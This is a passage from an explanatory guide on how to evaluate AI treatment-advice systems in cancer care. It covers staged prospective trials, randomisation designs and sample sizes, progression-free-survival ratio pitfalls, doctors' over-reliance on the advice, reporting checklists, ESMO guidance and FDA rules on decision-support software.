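Whether to give a treatment also depends on the alternatives. Suppose that, before the colorectal trials, a doctor had considered vemurafenib for Anna. Her chance of response would be 50% if the melanoma result carried over and 5% if it didn't. With standard chemotherapy it would be about 40%. If q is the probability that the result carries over, her overall chance with vemurafenib is 5 + 45q percent, which exceeds 40% only if q is above about 78%. For a patient with no useful option left, a much smaller q could justify trying the drug, though she would still face its side effects, which were severe in seven of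 the 21 patients Kopetz and colleagues treated.

One drug approval is a precedent for a middle course. The FDA granted accelerated approval to dabrafenib, another BRAF drug, combined with trametinib, which blocks the next step in the same pathway (FDA, 2022). Across 24 tumour types, 54 of 131 adults (41%) had responded. The approval covers any solid tumour with BRAF V600E except colorectal cancer, which is known to be resistant. It therefore includes tumour types that nobody in the studies had, but only for patients whose earlier treatment has failed and who have no satisfactory alternative.

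A hospital could apply similar rules to an AI system, blocking it where there is evidence that it fails or a strong biological reason to expect it to, and allowing it with a warning where the patient has few alternatives. Race is a poor basis for blocking. Switching a model off for Black patients because its developers recruited none would exclude them a second time, usually without any biological reason to expect failure. Close monitoring seems fairer, provided that someone acts on the results.

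### Gathering the missing evidence

A small trial linked to a larger one can test whether a known result applies to another group. Most of BREAKWATER's evidence concerned FOLFOX, so the investigators added a randomised cohort with FOLFIRI. According to the FDA, 64% of 73 patients responded to encorafenib, cetuximab and FOLFIRI, compared with 39% of 74 on FOLFIRI with or without bevacizumab. These rates are close to the 61% and 40% in the FOLFOX comparison. The FDA then approved encorafenib and cetuximab for use with fluorouracil-based chemotherapy, which includes both regimens.

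Basket trials link many small groups in this way. Hyman and colleagues planned to enrol 7, 13 or 19 patients per cancer, depending on early results, and regarded a 15% response rate as low and 45% as high. Even seven patients provide some information, because the chance that none responds is 32% if the true rate is 15% but only 1.5% if it is 45%.

Even these targets can be hard to reach. The breast cancer group closed with one patient. In the bile duct cancer group, one of eight patients responded, and the confidence interval for the response rate ran from under 1% to 53%. Lefkovits and colleagues found 36 studies of BRAF drugs outside melanoma, with 3,141 patients, but only five patients had pancreatic cancer and only three studies were randomised.

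Statisticians can use the results from every group in a basket trial to help estimate the effect in each one, but in this trial a simple hierarchical model would have raised the colorectal estimate towards the lung estimate. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* uses the trial to motivate its comparison of more flexible methods, some of which can treat a group as unrelated to the others.

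For groups too rare even for a basket trial, hospitals can share a registry. They would enter every patient from an untested group for whom the system gave advice, including those whose doctors ignored it, and save the prediction before treatment. They would also agree on when to stop using the system in a group. For example, they should suspend it if the model predicts a 50% response rate and none of the first seven patients on the recommended drug responds, because the chance of that is only 0.8% (0.5⁷) if the prediction is correct. A registry without a randomised comparison can reveal a failure this large, but it can't measure benefit.

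## Running a prospective trial of AI recommendations

Measuring benefit requires a prospective trial, which follows new patients from before they start treatment. Investigators can work up to one in stages, giving the AI more influence over care only after it has performed well at the previous stage.

| Stage | Who sees the AI's advice | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Silent evaluation | Only the research team | Whether the system works on current patients, and in time |
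| Disclosure after the decision | The tumour board, once it has recorded its plan | How often the advice changes a plan |
| Trial that randomises doctors | Half of the doctors, on test cases | Whether doctors write better plans |
| Single-arm trial | The doctors of every patient | Whether patients can get the treatment, and how many respond |
| Trial that randomises patients | Usually the doctors of half the patients | Whether patients do better |

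### Silent evaluation

In a silent evaluation, the system runs on current patients without affecting their care. The hospital would send Anna's case summary to the model the evening before the board meets and store the answer where her doctors can't open it. The research team would later compare the model's answer with the board's plan.

A prospective trial can test things that a study of old records can't, such as whether the information arrives in time. Suppose a hospital runs a model on 200 consecutive patients. For 20 of them, the genetic results arrive after the treatment meeting, and for another 10 the model gives no usable answer. If specialists find 136 of the other 170 recommendations acceptable, the model's acceptance rate is 80% for those 170 cases, but only 68% of all the patients would have had acceptable advice in time.

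Drug-ranking methods can go through the same stage. *Ex vivo drug response profiling for response and outcome prediction* describes SMARTrial, a prospective, non-interventional study of drug tests on blood cancer cells. The laboratory results did not direct treatment.

The team needs a rule for emergencies. If the model flags a potentially fatal interaction between a planned drug and one the patient already takes, nobody should withhold that information for the sake of the study. A doctor outside the board can read each answer soon after the meeting and intervene only if serious harm is likely. The team should count these interventions, because the evaluation is no longer silent for those patients.

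### Showing the advice after the board has decided

In the next stage, the tumor board records its plan and then reads the AI's. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind with 17 patients in Mainz, Germany. The researchers ran two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, on an ordinary notebook computer so that patient data stayed in the hospital. The board didn't know in advance which patients were in the study. The ethics committee allowed the board to change a plan only if a model raised a point the board had overlooked or misjudged.

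The board substantially improved one of 17 plans (6%, with an interval from 0% to 29%). Gemma had flagged an unchecked secondary finding on a staging scan, so the board added a follow-up examination but did not change the patient's cancer treatment.

The models did worse on treatment itself. Gemma's first choice matched the board's first-line treatment in six cases, and gpt-oss-20b's matched in seven. In another seven cases, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear recommendation. Board members flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of their 93 ratings of Gemma and 17% of their 83 ratings of gpt-oss-20b. Several members rated each answer, so these are percentages of ratings, not patients.

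Showing the advice last protects patients, but a board that has just agreed on a plan may be reluctant to reopen it. The committee's rule also discouraged changes when the model's treatment was only a reasonable alternative. The 6% therefore measures how often the models caught an oversight, not how much they would have influenced a board that read their advice first or whether that influence would have helped patients.

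### Trials that randomise doctors

Investigators can quickly test whether AI help improves written plans by randomising doctors to work on the same cases with or without it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports such a trial outside oncology, in 92 physicians from internal, emergency and family medicine. Each had an hour for five cases adapted from real patients. Physicians who could use GPT-4 as well as the usual resources averaged 43.0 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for those who had only the usual resources. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gap was 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2).

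The scoring rewarded good suggestions but did not penalise bad ones, so a physician who made three good suggestions would score the same as one who also made four harmful ones. Longer answers also tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gap to 3.7 points. A separate analysis of harm was more reassuring, as 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 received severe harm ratings, compared with 7.5% without it. However, the study used only five cases, which is a small sample of medicine regardless of how many physicians took part.

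A registered trial, NCT07504367, applies this design to cancer. According to Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT*, 40 junior doctors will write treatment reports for 20 patients' cases. One group will use a language model, and the other will use Google, journals and textbooks. Three experts will score the reports. The doctors have three to five years' experience, so even a clear improvement might not carry over to a board of senior specialists.

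Neither trial measures what happens to patients. A plan that experts rate highly can still fail because the patient refuses it, the hospital can't get the drug, or the drug doesn't work. Doctors may also choose different treatments when they know nobody will receive them.

### Single-arm trials

In a single-arm trial, every patient is eligible for the guided treatment and there is no randomised comparison group. This design suits early questions, such as whether a laboratory can produce a result in time and whether a new drug combination is tolerable.

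EXALT-1 tested a system that exposes a patient's blood cancer cells to drugs, photographs them, and uses image analysis to rank the drugs. *Image-based ex-vivo drug screening for patients with aggressive haematological malignancies* (Snijder, Vladimer and colleagues, 2017) reported interim results. *A tumor microenvironment model of chronic lymphocytic leukemia enables drug sensitivity testing* reports that 56 of the 143 patients in the trial received treatment guided by the test. Thirty of the 56 (54%), or 21% of everyone tested, went more than 1.3 times as long without progression as on their previous treatment. CancerNetwork's *Artificial Intelligence–Supported Precision Medicine Platform Improves Treatment Outcomes in Hematologic Cancers*, which relies on a press release from the company behind the system, gives the same 54% after a median follow-up of 23.9 months.

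In Singapore, researchers used the QPOP program to rank drug combinations for people whose lymphoma had returned or resisted treatment. *Prospective Clinical Validation of a Combinatorial Functional Precision Medicine Platform* reports on 117 patients. QPOP's predictions matched the outcome in 74.5% of evaluable cases, and 59% of patients who received QPOP-guided combinations responded. CSI Singapore (2025), whose researchers helped lead the study, reports that these patients had a 44% lower risk of progression than patients on standard salvage chemotherapy. But clinicians decided who got the guided treatment, which could explain some of the difference.

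In I-PREDICT, a molecular tumour board, rather than a program, suggested drugs to match as many of a tumour's genetic changes as possible. According to UC San Diego Health's *Personalizing Cancer Treatments Significantly Improve Outcome Success* (2026), 210 patients received 157 different regimens, including 103 combinations that nobody had tested before. Doctors started the new combinations at reduced doses. Severe drug-related side effects affected 6.5% of patients on these combinations and 15.5% of those on established regimens, according to HealthDay's *Personalized Biomarker Matching With Customized Oncology Drug Combos Feasible* (2026). This is useful to anyone testing an AI that proposes untried combinations, because it shows that cautious dosing can make them tolerable. It is much harder to tell from a single-arm trial whether they work better than standard treatment.

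### Comparing patients with their own past

EXALT-1 used the *PFS ratio*, which is a patient's progression-free survival (PFS) on the new treatment divided by their PFS on the previous one. Investigators usually count a ratio of 1.3 or more as a benefit. This method lets each patient serve as their own control, but many patients pass the threshold even when the new treatment is no better than the old one.

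Suppose a patient's risk of progression is λ per month on both treatments and never changes. If the first PFS lasted t months, the chance that the second lasts at least 1.3t is e^(−1.3λt). Averaging over all possible values of t gives

∫ λe^(−λt) × e^(−1.3λt) dt = 1 / (1 + 1.3) = 43%

The result doesn't depend on λ, so it holds for a mixture of slow and fast cancers. EXALT-1's 54% is higher, but the trial had only 56 patients, so its 95% confidence interval, about 40% to 67%, includes 43%.

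A comparison figure of 43% may be too demanding for EXALT-1. *The Growth Modulation Index (GMI) as an Efficacy Outcome* notes that a later treatment can be expected to hold the cancer back for less time than an earlier one, even if the drugs are equally effective. If the risk of progression doubles from one treatment to the next, only 1 / (1 + 2.6) = 28% of patients pass. Without a control group, nobody knows the right comparison figure. Nichetti, Hüllein and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking progression-free survival ratio as primary endpoint in precision oncology clinical trials*, note that one trial set its minimum at 15% and another at 40% or 50%. They reanalysed five trials with more than 800 patients and found that a median of 33% passed.

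They also warn that a very short first PFS inflates the ratio. If a patient's previous treatment failed after one month, the new one needs to last only about nine days longer to count as a success. Nichetti and colleagues suggest treating any first PFS under two months as two months.

The timing of scans can also create a false appearance of benefit. *Impact of the timing of tumor assessments on median progression-free survival* examines this problem. Anna has a scan every 8 to 12 weeks. If her cancer started growing in week 7 of each treatment, and her doctors scanned her at week 8 of the first and week 12 of the second, her recorded PFS would be 8 weeks and then 12. The ratio would be 1.5, although the drugs did equally well.

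Finally, many patients never get a ratio. *Drug Development in Tissue-Agnostic Indications* found that in all but one of the trials it reviewed, only 13% to 36% of patients were evaluable.

### Comparing well-matched and poorly matched patients

I-PREDICT's main evidence of benefit is that patients with higher *matching scores* had longer progression-free and overall survival. The score reflects the percentage of a tumour's genetic changes that the drugs target, so patients whose tumours have few changes can get a high score more easily. A drug that targets one change gives a score of 100% if the tumour has one relevant change, and 20% if it has five. If tumours with fewer changes also grow more slowly, patients with high scores will live longer even if the drugs do nothing.

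HealthDay reports that the association between higher scores and better outcomes was independent of other factors, and that results did not vary with the number or dose of drugs. This makes it less likely that patients with high scores did better just because they were fit enough for more treatment. Unrecorded differences between patients could still explain the association. UC San Diego Health describes the study as groundwork for a randomised trial.

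A trial's result can also depend on how a match is defined. *Multi-omic analysis in carcinoma of unknown primary (CUP)* analysed the same 62 patients in two ways. Median progression-free survival was 3.7 months in patients with any matched drug and 3.8 months in those without. When the researchers instead divided the patients at a matching score of 50%, the median was 10.4 months in the higher-scoring group and 2.8 months in the lower-scoring group. Investigators therefore need to fix the definition before they see any outcomes.

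### Three ways to randomise patients

A single PubMed search in late 2026 found no completed trial that randomised cancer patients between treatment chosen by an AI system and treatment chosen in the usual way, though one search can miss trials. A systematic review, *AI-Assisted Chemotherapy Regimen Selection and Its Effects on Clinical Outcomes*, covers 15 studies of AI-guided chemotherapy decisions, most of which analysed existing data.

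Investigators who want to run such a trial have three main designs.

| Design | Whom they randomise | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| By strategy | Every eligible patient, to care with or without AI advice | The effect of using the system, including delays and ignored advice | Many patients get the same treatment in both arms |
| Within score groups | Patients the AI has already scored, to treatment A or B | Whether the score predicts benefit | Practical only with a few treatments |
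| Disagreements only | Patients for whom the AI and the doctor chose differently, to one plan or the other | Whose choices work better | Both plans must be acceptable |

BALANCE, a prostate cancer trial, uses the second design with a gene-expression marker instead of an AI model. The investigators measured the marker first, then randomly assigned men within each marker group to radiotherapy plus either apalutamide, a hormone-blocking drug, or a placebo. This design suits a test that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to add hormone therapy, but it would be impractical for a language model that can recommend hundreds of regimens.

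For such a model, researchers must choose between the other two designs, and their choice greatly affects the size of the trial. Suppose the AI and the doctors disagree on 30% of patients. Among those patients, 40% would do well on the doctors' plan and 50% would do well on the AI's. Among the other 70%, the AI and the doctors choose the same treatment, and 40% do well.

If the investigators randomise everyone by strategy, the AI arm's success rate is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43%, against 40% in the other arm. The 10-point benefit has become a 3-point difference, because most patients get the same treatment either way. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each arm needs about

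n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial would need about 4,200 patients per arm to distinguish rates of 40% and 43%, but only about 385 per arm to distinguish 40% and 50%. To find the 770 disagreements needed for the smaller trial, the investigators would have to assess about 2,570 patients, but they would need to randomise and follow only the 770.

In a trial that randomises only disagreements, the doctor must record a plan before anyone reveals the AI's, or the disagreements can't be identified. Someone must also check that the AI's plan is safe enough to offer. If the AI proposed FOLFIRI for Anna where her board chose FOLFOX, it would be reasonable to randomise her between them. If it proposed vemurafenib alone, it wouldn't be, and the investigators should count her as excluded for a dangerous recommendation, because leaving such patients out of the results would make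 the AI look safer than it is.

The calculation also assumes that patients get the plan they are assigned. If doctors follow the AI's plan for only 60% of the patients assigned to it and use their own for the rest, the difference shrinks from 10 points to 6 and each arm needs about 1,065 patients.

### ROME

The ROME trial is a good model for testing a recommendation process, although its recommendations came from a human molecular tumour board. Marchetti, Curigliano and colleagues (2025), in *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors*, describe how 40 Italian centres recruited patients whose cancer had progressed after one or two treatments. The trial took these steps:

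1. The team screened 1,794 patients with genetic tests on tumour tissue and blood.
2. The board discussed the 897 who had a potentially treatable genetic change.
3. It proposed 425 for randomisation, of whom 25 deteriorated before it could happen.
4. The investigators randomly assigned 200 of the remaining 400 to the board's treatment and 200 to standard care.

| Outcome | Board's treatment | Standard care |
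|---|---|---|
| Tumour responded | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Median PFS | 3.5 months | 2.8 months |
| Free of progression at 12 months | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Median OS | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Severe side effects | 40.0% | 52.5% |

The hazard ratio was 0.66 for progression-free survival (PFS) (interval 0.53 to 0.82) and 0.92 for overall survival (0.72 to 1.19). Median PFS differed by only three weeks because many cancers in both arms had progressed by the first scans, but a minority of patients did much better on the board's treatment.

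ROME randomised patients after the board had found a match. This is part of the trial's strength, because it avoids much of the dilution in a pure strategy trial. If ROME had randomised all 1,794 screened patients and the unmatched patients had received the same care in both arms, the difference in response would have been about 1.7 points instead of 7.5. However, the results apply only to the 22% of screened patients who had a match and stayed well enough to be randomised.

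About half of the patients on standard care switched to the matched treatment when their cancer progressed, which probably made any survival benefit look smaller than it was. The abstract gives this crossover rate as 52% and the text as 59%. Most likely, both figures count the same roughly 105 patients who switched, but the first is a share of the 200 assigned to standard care and the second is a share of the 179 who started it.

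The results warrant caution because doctors and patients knew the assigned treatment and local doctors judged the response, so hopes for the matched drugs could have influenced their assessments. The investigators also finalised the analysis plan for the published results in January 2025, after freezing the database. However, the board could suggest changes to the control patients' care too, which may have made the arms more alike and led the trial to understate any benefit.

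ROME did not isolate the board's skill, which is a deeper problem for anyone copying the design. Patients in the matched arm had early access to drugs that the others could get only after their cancer progressed. A drug that works will help patients even if a very simple rule selects it. In ROME, 153 patients had tumours with many mutations or a fault in DNA repair called microsatellite instability, and the board usually chose immunotherapy for them. Their responses work out at 22 of 77 patients in the matched arm and 10 of 76 on standard care. Among everyone else, the figures were 13 of 123 and 10 of 124. Twelve of the 15 additional responses therefore came from patients whom a simple rule based on those two tumour features could have selected.

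The board may still be useful for the others. Among 58 patients with changes in HER2 or a related gene, the hazard ratio for progression-free survival was 0.42, though Marchetti and colleagues call the subgroup results exploratory. But an AI trial with the same design could succeed because of its drugs, and the developers would credit the AI. Giving both arms access to the same drugs would prevent this. A third arm, treated according to a few simple rules, would show whether the AI improves on those rules.

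### EXALT-2

EXALT-1's investigators are now running the randomised trial that their earlier results justified. *Comparing functional and genomic-based precision medicine in blood cancer patients* (Kazianka, Pichler and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 55 patients. Every patient has both a drug test on living cells and a genetic test. The investigators then randomise patients to treatment guided by the drug test, the genetic test or the physician's choice, and the tumour board sees only the results for the assigned arm. The investigators can also silently evaluate the hidden test in the same patients, because its results don't influence treatment.

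In the early experience, 14 of the 43 randomised patients changed arm because a test failed or found no treatment, which shows how easily a strategy trial can lose its randomisation.

| Arm | Assigned | Completed at least one cycle in this arm |
|---|---|---|
| Drug test | 18 | 7 |
| Genetic test | 15 | 8 |
| Physician's choice | 10 | 14 |

Kazianka and colleagues describe the 29 patients in the last column as the group for the final efficacy analysis. That group leaves out ten people who deteriorated before finishing a cycle, six of them on treatment guided by the drug test, one on genetically guided treatment and three on the physician's choice. Excluding them would bias the results most in favor of the drug test. The safer main analysis is by *intention to treat*, which counts every patient in the arm they were assigned to, whatever treatment they got.

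The trial may also be too small. Its sample size calculation assumes that 15% of patients on the physician's choice will reach a PFS ratio of 1.3, compared with 50% in each of the guided arms. If the control figure is closer to the 33% that Nichetti and colleagues found, 50 patients per arm would give only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. A difference between the two tests would be even harder to detect, because they identified at least one of the same drugs in 12 of the 20 patients who had both results.

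The investigators will report efficacy only for the full 150 patients, and the Medical University of Vienna's *Comprehensive Genomic Profiling and Next Generation Functional Drug Screening* lists the trial as still recruiting.

### Choosing the endpoint

Tumor response is quick to measure, but a higher response rate did not clearly lead to longer survival in ROME, although it did in BREAKWATER. If a trial uses response or progression-free survival, specialists who don't know which arm the patient is in should read the scans, and both arms need the same scan schedule.

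Overall survival doesn't depend on how scans are read, but measuring it can require a huge trial. A trial with equal arms needs about 31.4 / (ln HR)² events for an 80% chance of detecting a given hazard ratio (HR). That is about 180 events for the hazard ratio of 0.66 that ROME found for progression-free survival, and about 4,500 deaths for the 0.92 it found for overall survival. Letting control patients switch to the AI's plan after progression shrinks the survival difference further. Investigators who want an answer about survival should decide before the trial starts whether to allow switching, and explain the decision to patients.

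When an AI covers many cancers, the trial needs a measure of success that suits them all. Surviving six months without progression would be a modest goal in early breast cancer but an excellent result in pancreatic cancer. One solution is to set a separate time point for each cancer, and to randomise patients within each cancer so that the arms have the same mix of cancers.

Some AI recommendations aim to spare patients a treatment, such as hormone therapy when an ArteraAI test is negative. A trial of such a recommendation needs to show that outcomes are worse by no more than an agreed margin and that side effects are fewer. If 80% of patients do well and the margin is 5 percentage points, the trial needs about 1,000 patients per arm. Investigators should justify the margin as carefully as the sample size, because it sets how many extra treatment failures they are willing to risk missing.

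### Doctors who learn from the AI

A doctor who sees the AI's advice for one patient may use the same idea for a later patient in the control arm. This *contamination* makes the AI look less useful than it is. In the trial of disagreements, suppose doctors start using the AI's choice for a quarter of control patients. The control arm's success rate rises from 40% to 42.5%, the difference between arms falls to 7.5 points, and each arm needs about 690 patients instead of 385.

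Investigators can avoid this by randomising whole tumour boards. Boards in the control arm never see the advice, but the model runs silently there so that the investigators can still identify disagreements. The drawback is that patients of the same board tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. With m patients per board, the trial must be larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

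where ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a board. With 50 patients per board and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so each arm needs about 760 patients from 16 boards. In this example, that is slightly more than the contaminated trial would need. Randomising boards is still the better choice if contamination could be heavy, because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias from contamination.

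### Over-reliance

Doctors can also trust the AI too much and replace a correct plan with a wrong one. An average improvement can hide these errors. Suppose doctors are right in 150 of 200 cases before they see the AI's advice. After seeing it, they correct 20 mistakes but abandon 10 correct decisions, so they are right in 160 cases. Their accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, even though the advice led to a worse plan for 10 patients.

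To find these cases, investigators should record the doctor's first plan, the AI's advice, the final plan and the reason for any change. Specialists who don't know which plan came first can then judge both. A separate exercise on invented cases, with deliberate errors in the advice, would also be useful. For Anna's case, the AI could recommend encorafenib without cetuximab. Investigators would then compare how many doctors accept that advice with how many leave out cetuximab when they get no advice.

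The GPT-4 study provides some evidence of the problem. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7 and physicians using it averaged 43.0, so on this test their judgement added nothing measurable to the model's answers. This evidence is weak because the interval for the difference extended about 8 points either way. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, which suggests that they weren't simply pasting in its answers.

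Making doctors commit to a treatment plan before they see the AI's advice probably reduces over-reliance on it. But if the hospital will later show the advice straight away, a trial that shows it only after doctors have committed will underestimate the risk of over-reliance. The trial should show the advice at the same point as routine care will.

### When the model changes during the trial

A cancer trial can recruit for years, and the language model being tested may be several versions out of date by the end. Using the same version throughout gives a clear result, but that result may be obsolete. Updating the model halfway can give a result that is wrong for both versions. If the old version has no effect and the new one raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, a trial with equal numbers of patients on each will find a gain of about 5 points.

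Changes made during a trial also complicate trials without AI. In October 2022, ROME added new drugs to the list the board could choose from. EXALT-2 added a second type of drug test after the first had produced reports for only eight of 20 samples. Doctors could then choose between the two tests, so the trial can't clearly show how well either one works.

Before recruitment, investigators should write down what would justify updating the AI system, such as a serious safety fault or the supplier withdrawing the model. They should never use the trial's outcomes to decide when to update. When a new version arrives, they can run it on the patients already in the trial, without showing clinicians the output, and count how often its recommendation differs from the old one's. Pooling the two versions is reasonable if the recommended treatment changes for 1% of patients, but a version that changes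 it for 20% is a different intervention and needs its own results. Either way, investigators should report the version, which is an item on reporting checklists for AI trials.

A *platform trial* compares several arms with a shared control group, and investigators can add or close an arm without starting a new trial. This design suits a model that is updated during the trial, because each new version can enter as a new arm. Investigators should compare patients in that arm only with control patients randomised during the same period, because newly approved drugs may have improved standard care since the trial began.

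## Meeting reporting and regulatory standards, and checking after release

Most hospitals that use an AI system will not have run its trials, so they have to judge it from published studies, from what a regulator has authorised and, once it is in use, from how it performs for their own patients.

### Reporting checklists

Researchers have agreed on checklists for each stage of testing. Most list what a study report should include, while PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether a study's design could have biased its result.

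| Checklist | Used for | Most important items for treatment advice |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that build or test a prediction model | Source of the patients, missing data, sample size, performance in subgroups |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Studies of language models | Exact version and date, prompts and settings, who scored the answers and how |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging studies of prediction models | Possible bias from the choice of patients, predictors, outcome or analysis |
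| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use in live care | Who used the system, how often they departed from its advice, errors and harms |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Trial protocols | Version, required inputs, how the advice enters the decision |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Reports of finished trials | The same items, plus an analysis of the system's errors |

A study may need more than one checklist. In the Mainz trial, a tumour board read two language models' advice on 17 patients. DECIDE-AI is relevant because this was early live use, and TRIPOD-LLM because the trial used language models.

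A complete report can describe a weak study. For example, a developer could openly report using the test patients' data to choose a model's features, which would still make the AUROC too high. A reader who works through PROBAST+AI's questions about the analysis should notice this error. Even a study with a low risk of bias may support only a modest claim, such as that a model is prognostic.

Full reporting is still worth insisting on because it lets readers find a study's weaknesses. Readers know about the single long chat in Palzer and colleagues' liver cancer study only because the paper reported it.

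### ESMO's requirements for AI-based biomarkers

An AI-based biomarker is a measurement or score that a program derives from data such as slides, scans or medical records. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues) divides these biomarkers into classes and sets the minimum evidence required for each. A panel of 37 experts agreed on the requirements over four rounds of voting. The examples about Anna below are invented.

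| Class | What the program does | Example for Anna | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Measures a known marker from the usual data | Scores HER2 staining on her biopsy | Agreement with at least two experts, each blinded to the other and to the AI |
| B | Infers a known marker from different data | Predicts BRAF V600E from an ordinary slide | Comparison with the standard laboratory test |
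| C1 | Predicts outcome | Forecasts her survival | Past trial data or high-quality records, and comparison with established prognostic markers |
| C2 | Predicts the effect of a treatment | Predicts how much encorafenib would help her | As for C1, but with at least two treatment groups, and a prospective trial if the treatment is new |

The class depends on what the program claims, so programs in all four classes can use the same slide as input. A class B program meant to replace the laboratory test also needs evidence from patients' outcomes. Some programs can only select patients for further testing. Aldea and colleagues give the example of KRAS G12C inhibitors, which doctors can't prescribe based only on a prediction that a tumour has some KRAS mutation. Likewise, a program that detected BRAF mutations without distinguishing V600E from the others could not justify giving Anna encorafenib.

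The C2 requirements are somewhat flexible. The panel reached no consensus on whether a test that predicts response to a *standard* treatment needs a prospective trial. The panel would also accept comparison with a validated predictive biomarker instead of two treatment groups. Aldea and colleagues list the ArteraAI test as a C2 biomarker. It predicts benefit from hormone therapy, a standard treatment, and its main evidence comes from stored samples.

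The panel made ground truth (the reference answer), performance and generalisability essential, but made fairness checks only a recommendation. It reasoned that fairness concerns bias within a single cohort, which early evaluations may not address. This is a weak reason for a test that is ready for clinical use. A cohort from ten countries could still include too few frail patients to show whether the test works for them, so a hospital should ask for the subgroup results anyway.

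Aldea and colleagues also want researchers to calculate the sample size in advance, but their example seems to contain a mistake. They report that 2,750 patients with 550 events would estimate the AUROC to within ±0.047. The usual Hanley–McNeil formula gives about ±0.023 for that sample if the AUROC is 0.80, so 0.047 is probably the full width of the interval. About 600 patients with 120 events would be enough for ±0.05. For a C2 test, however, the sample size should depend on the treatment interaction.

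### ESMO's guidance on language models

ESMO published separate guidance on language models, known as ELCAP, in 2025. According to *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), 20 experts sorted the uses into three types. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Safe use of LLMs in oncology* (2025) summarises what each type needs:

- Type 1 tools, such as chatbots that explain symptoms, talk to patients. They should work within supervised care, with a clear way to reach a professional.
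- Type 2 tools help professionals make decisions. They need formal validation and openly stated limitations, and a human remains accountable for the decision.
- Type 3 tools run in the background of hospital records, for example to extract data or match patients to trials. They need testing before use, continuous monitoring, and a new validation when processes or data sources change.

A model that advises Anna's tumour board is type 2. "Formal validation" could mean anything from a concordance study to a randomised trial, so the hospital has to decide which claim it wants validated. If a type 3 tool writes the board's case summaries, the hospital should monitor it as carefully as the model that gives the advice, because a summary that omits the BRAF result could undermine good advice.

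ELCAP covers models that work under supervision to assist people. The panel left autonomous agents to future guidance, so ELCAP would not cover a system that ordered Anna's genetic tests by itself.

### When software is a medical device in the United States

Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device law in 2016. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

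1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a gene sequencer.
2. It works from medical information, such as test reports, guidelines and published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

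The table applies the FDA's examples, some of them from other diseases, to programs that might advise on Anna's treatment.

| Program | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Analyses her biopsy slide | Yes |
| Reads the sequencer's file of gene variants and recommends approved drugs | Yes |
| Takes the reported result of an FDA-authorised mutation test and lists the approved drugs that go with it | No, if doctors can review the basis |
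| Ranks approved drugs from published studies, supplies the full reports and shows which studies fit her best | No |
| Ranks them in the same way, but without the full reports or the best-fitting studies | Yes |
| Gives its advice to Anna instead of her doctor | Yes |

The second and third programs could produce the same list from the same mutation, but the law treats them differently because the second interprets the sequencing data, while the third starts from the result of an authorised test.

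The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and a minor correction on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

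The definition matters in Anna's case because the guidelines give her several acceptable regimens, so a program that named only one would seem to be a regulated device. But one of the FDA's examples of the lenient policy is software that recommends a specific antibiotic, even though doctors often have more than one suitable antibiotic. A developer can avoid the uncertainty by offering a ranked list, but that may change little in practice because a busy doctor can take the first drug listed. The FDA warns of this kind of over-reliance, which it calls *automation bias*.

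### What evidence the FDA requires

If software meets the four conditions, its developer needs no FDA authorisation and doesn't have to show the agency that the advice is good. A ranked list of chemotherapy drugs can therefore reach doctors without any test of whether using it improves patients' outcomes.

For software that is a medical device, the evidence the FDA requires depends on the route to market. In a *510(k)* submission, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. The *De Novo* route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, the most demanding route, which usually requires clinical trials. Aldea and colleagues assumed that new AI biomarkers would be in the high-risk class, but the FDA authorised ArteraAI Prostate for prognosis through the De Novo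 route.

Authorisation also doesn't guarantee good clinical evidence. Aldea and colleagues cite a finding that clinical validation data were missing for more than 40% of FDA-authorised AI devices in 2024. Some tests on sale have never been through FDA review, because laboratories that develop and run their own tests come under a separate US system, CLIA, which mainly covers the quality of laboratory work.

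The FDA also withdrew its advice on evidence in *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation* on 7 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). In that document, the FDA had asked developers to show that a program's output is linked to the disease, is computed correctly, and is useful in the intended patients. The decision-support guidance still listed the document among existing policies three weeks after the withdrawal.

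The FDA recommends that developers tell doctors enough to judge whether the data represent their own patients, including by sex, ethnicity, disease and hospital. It also recommends pointing out groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. In one example, a program trained on 100,000 mammography cases from ten sites fails the fourth condition, partly because doctors can't see how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups. These recommendations concern disclosure, not testing, so a developer could follow them by stating that nobody has tested the program in Black patients.

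### Rules in the European Union

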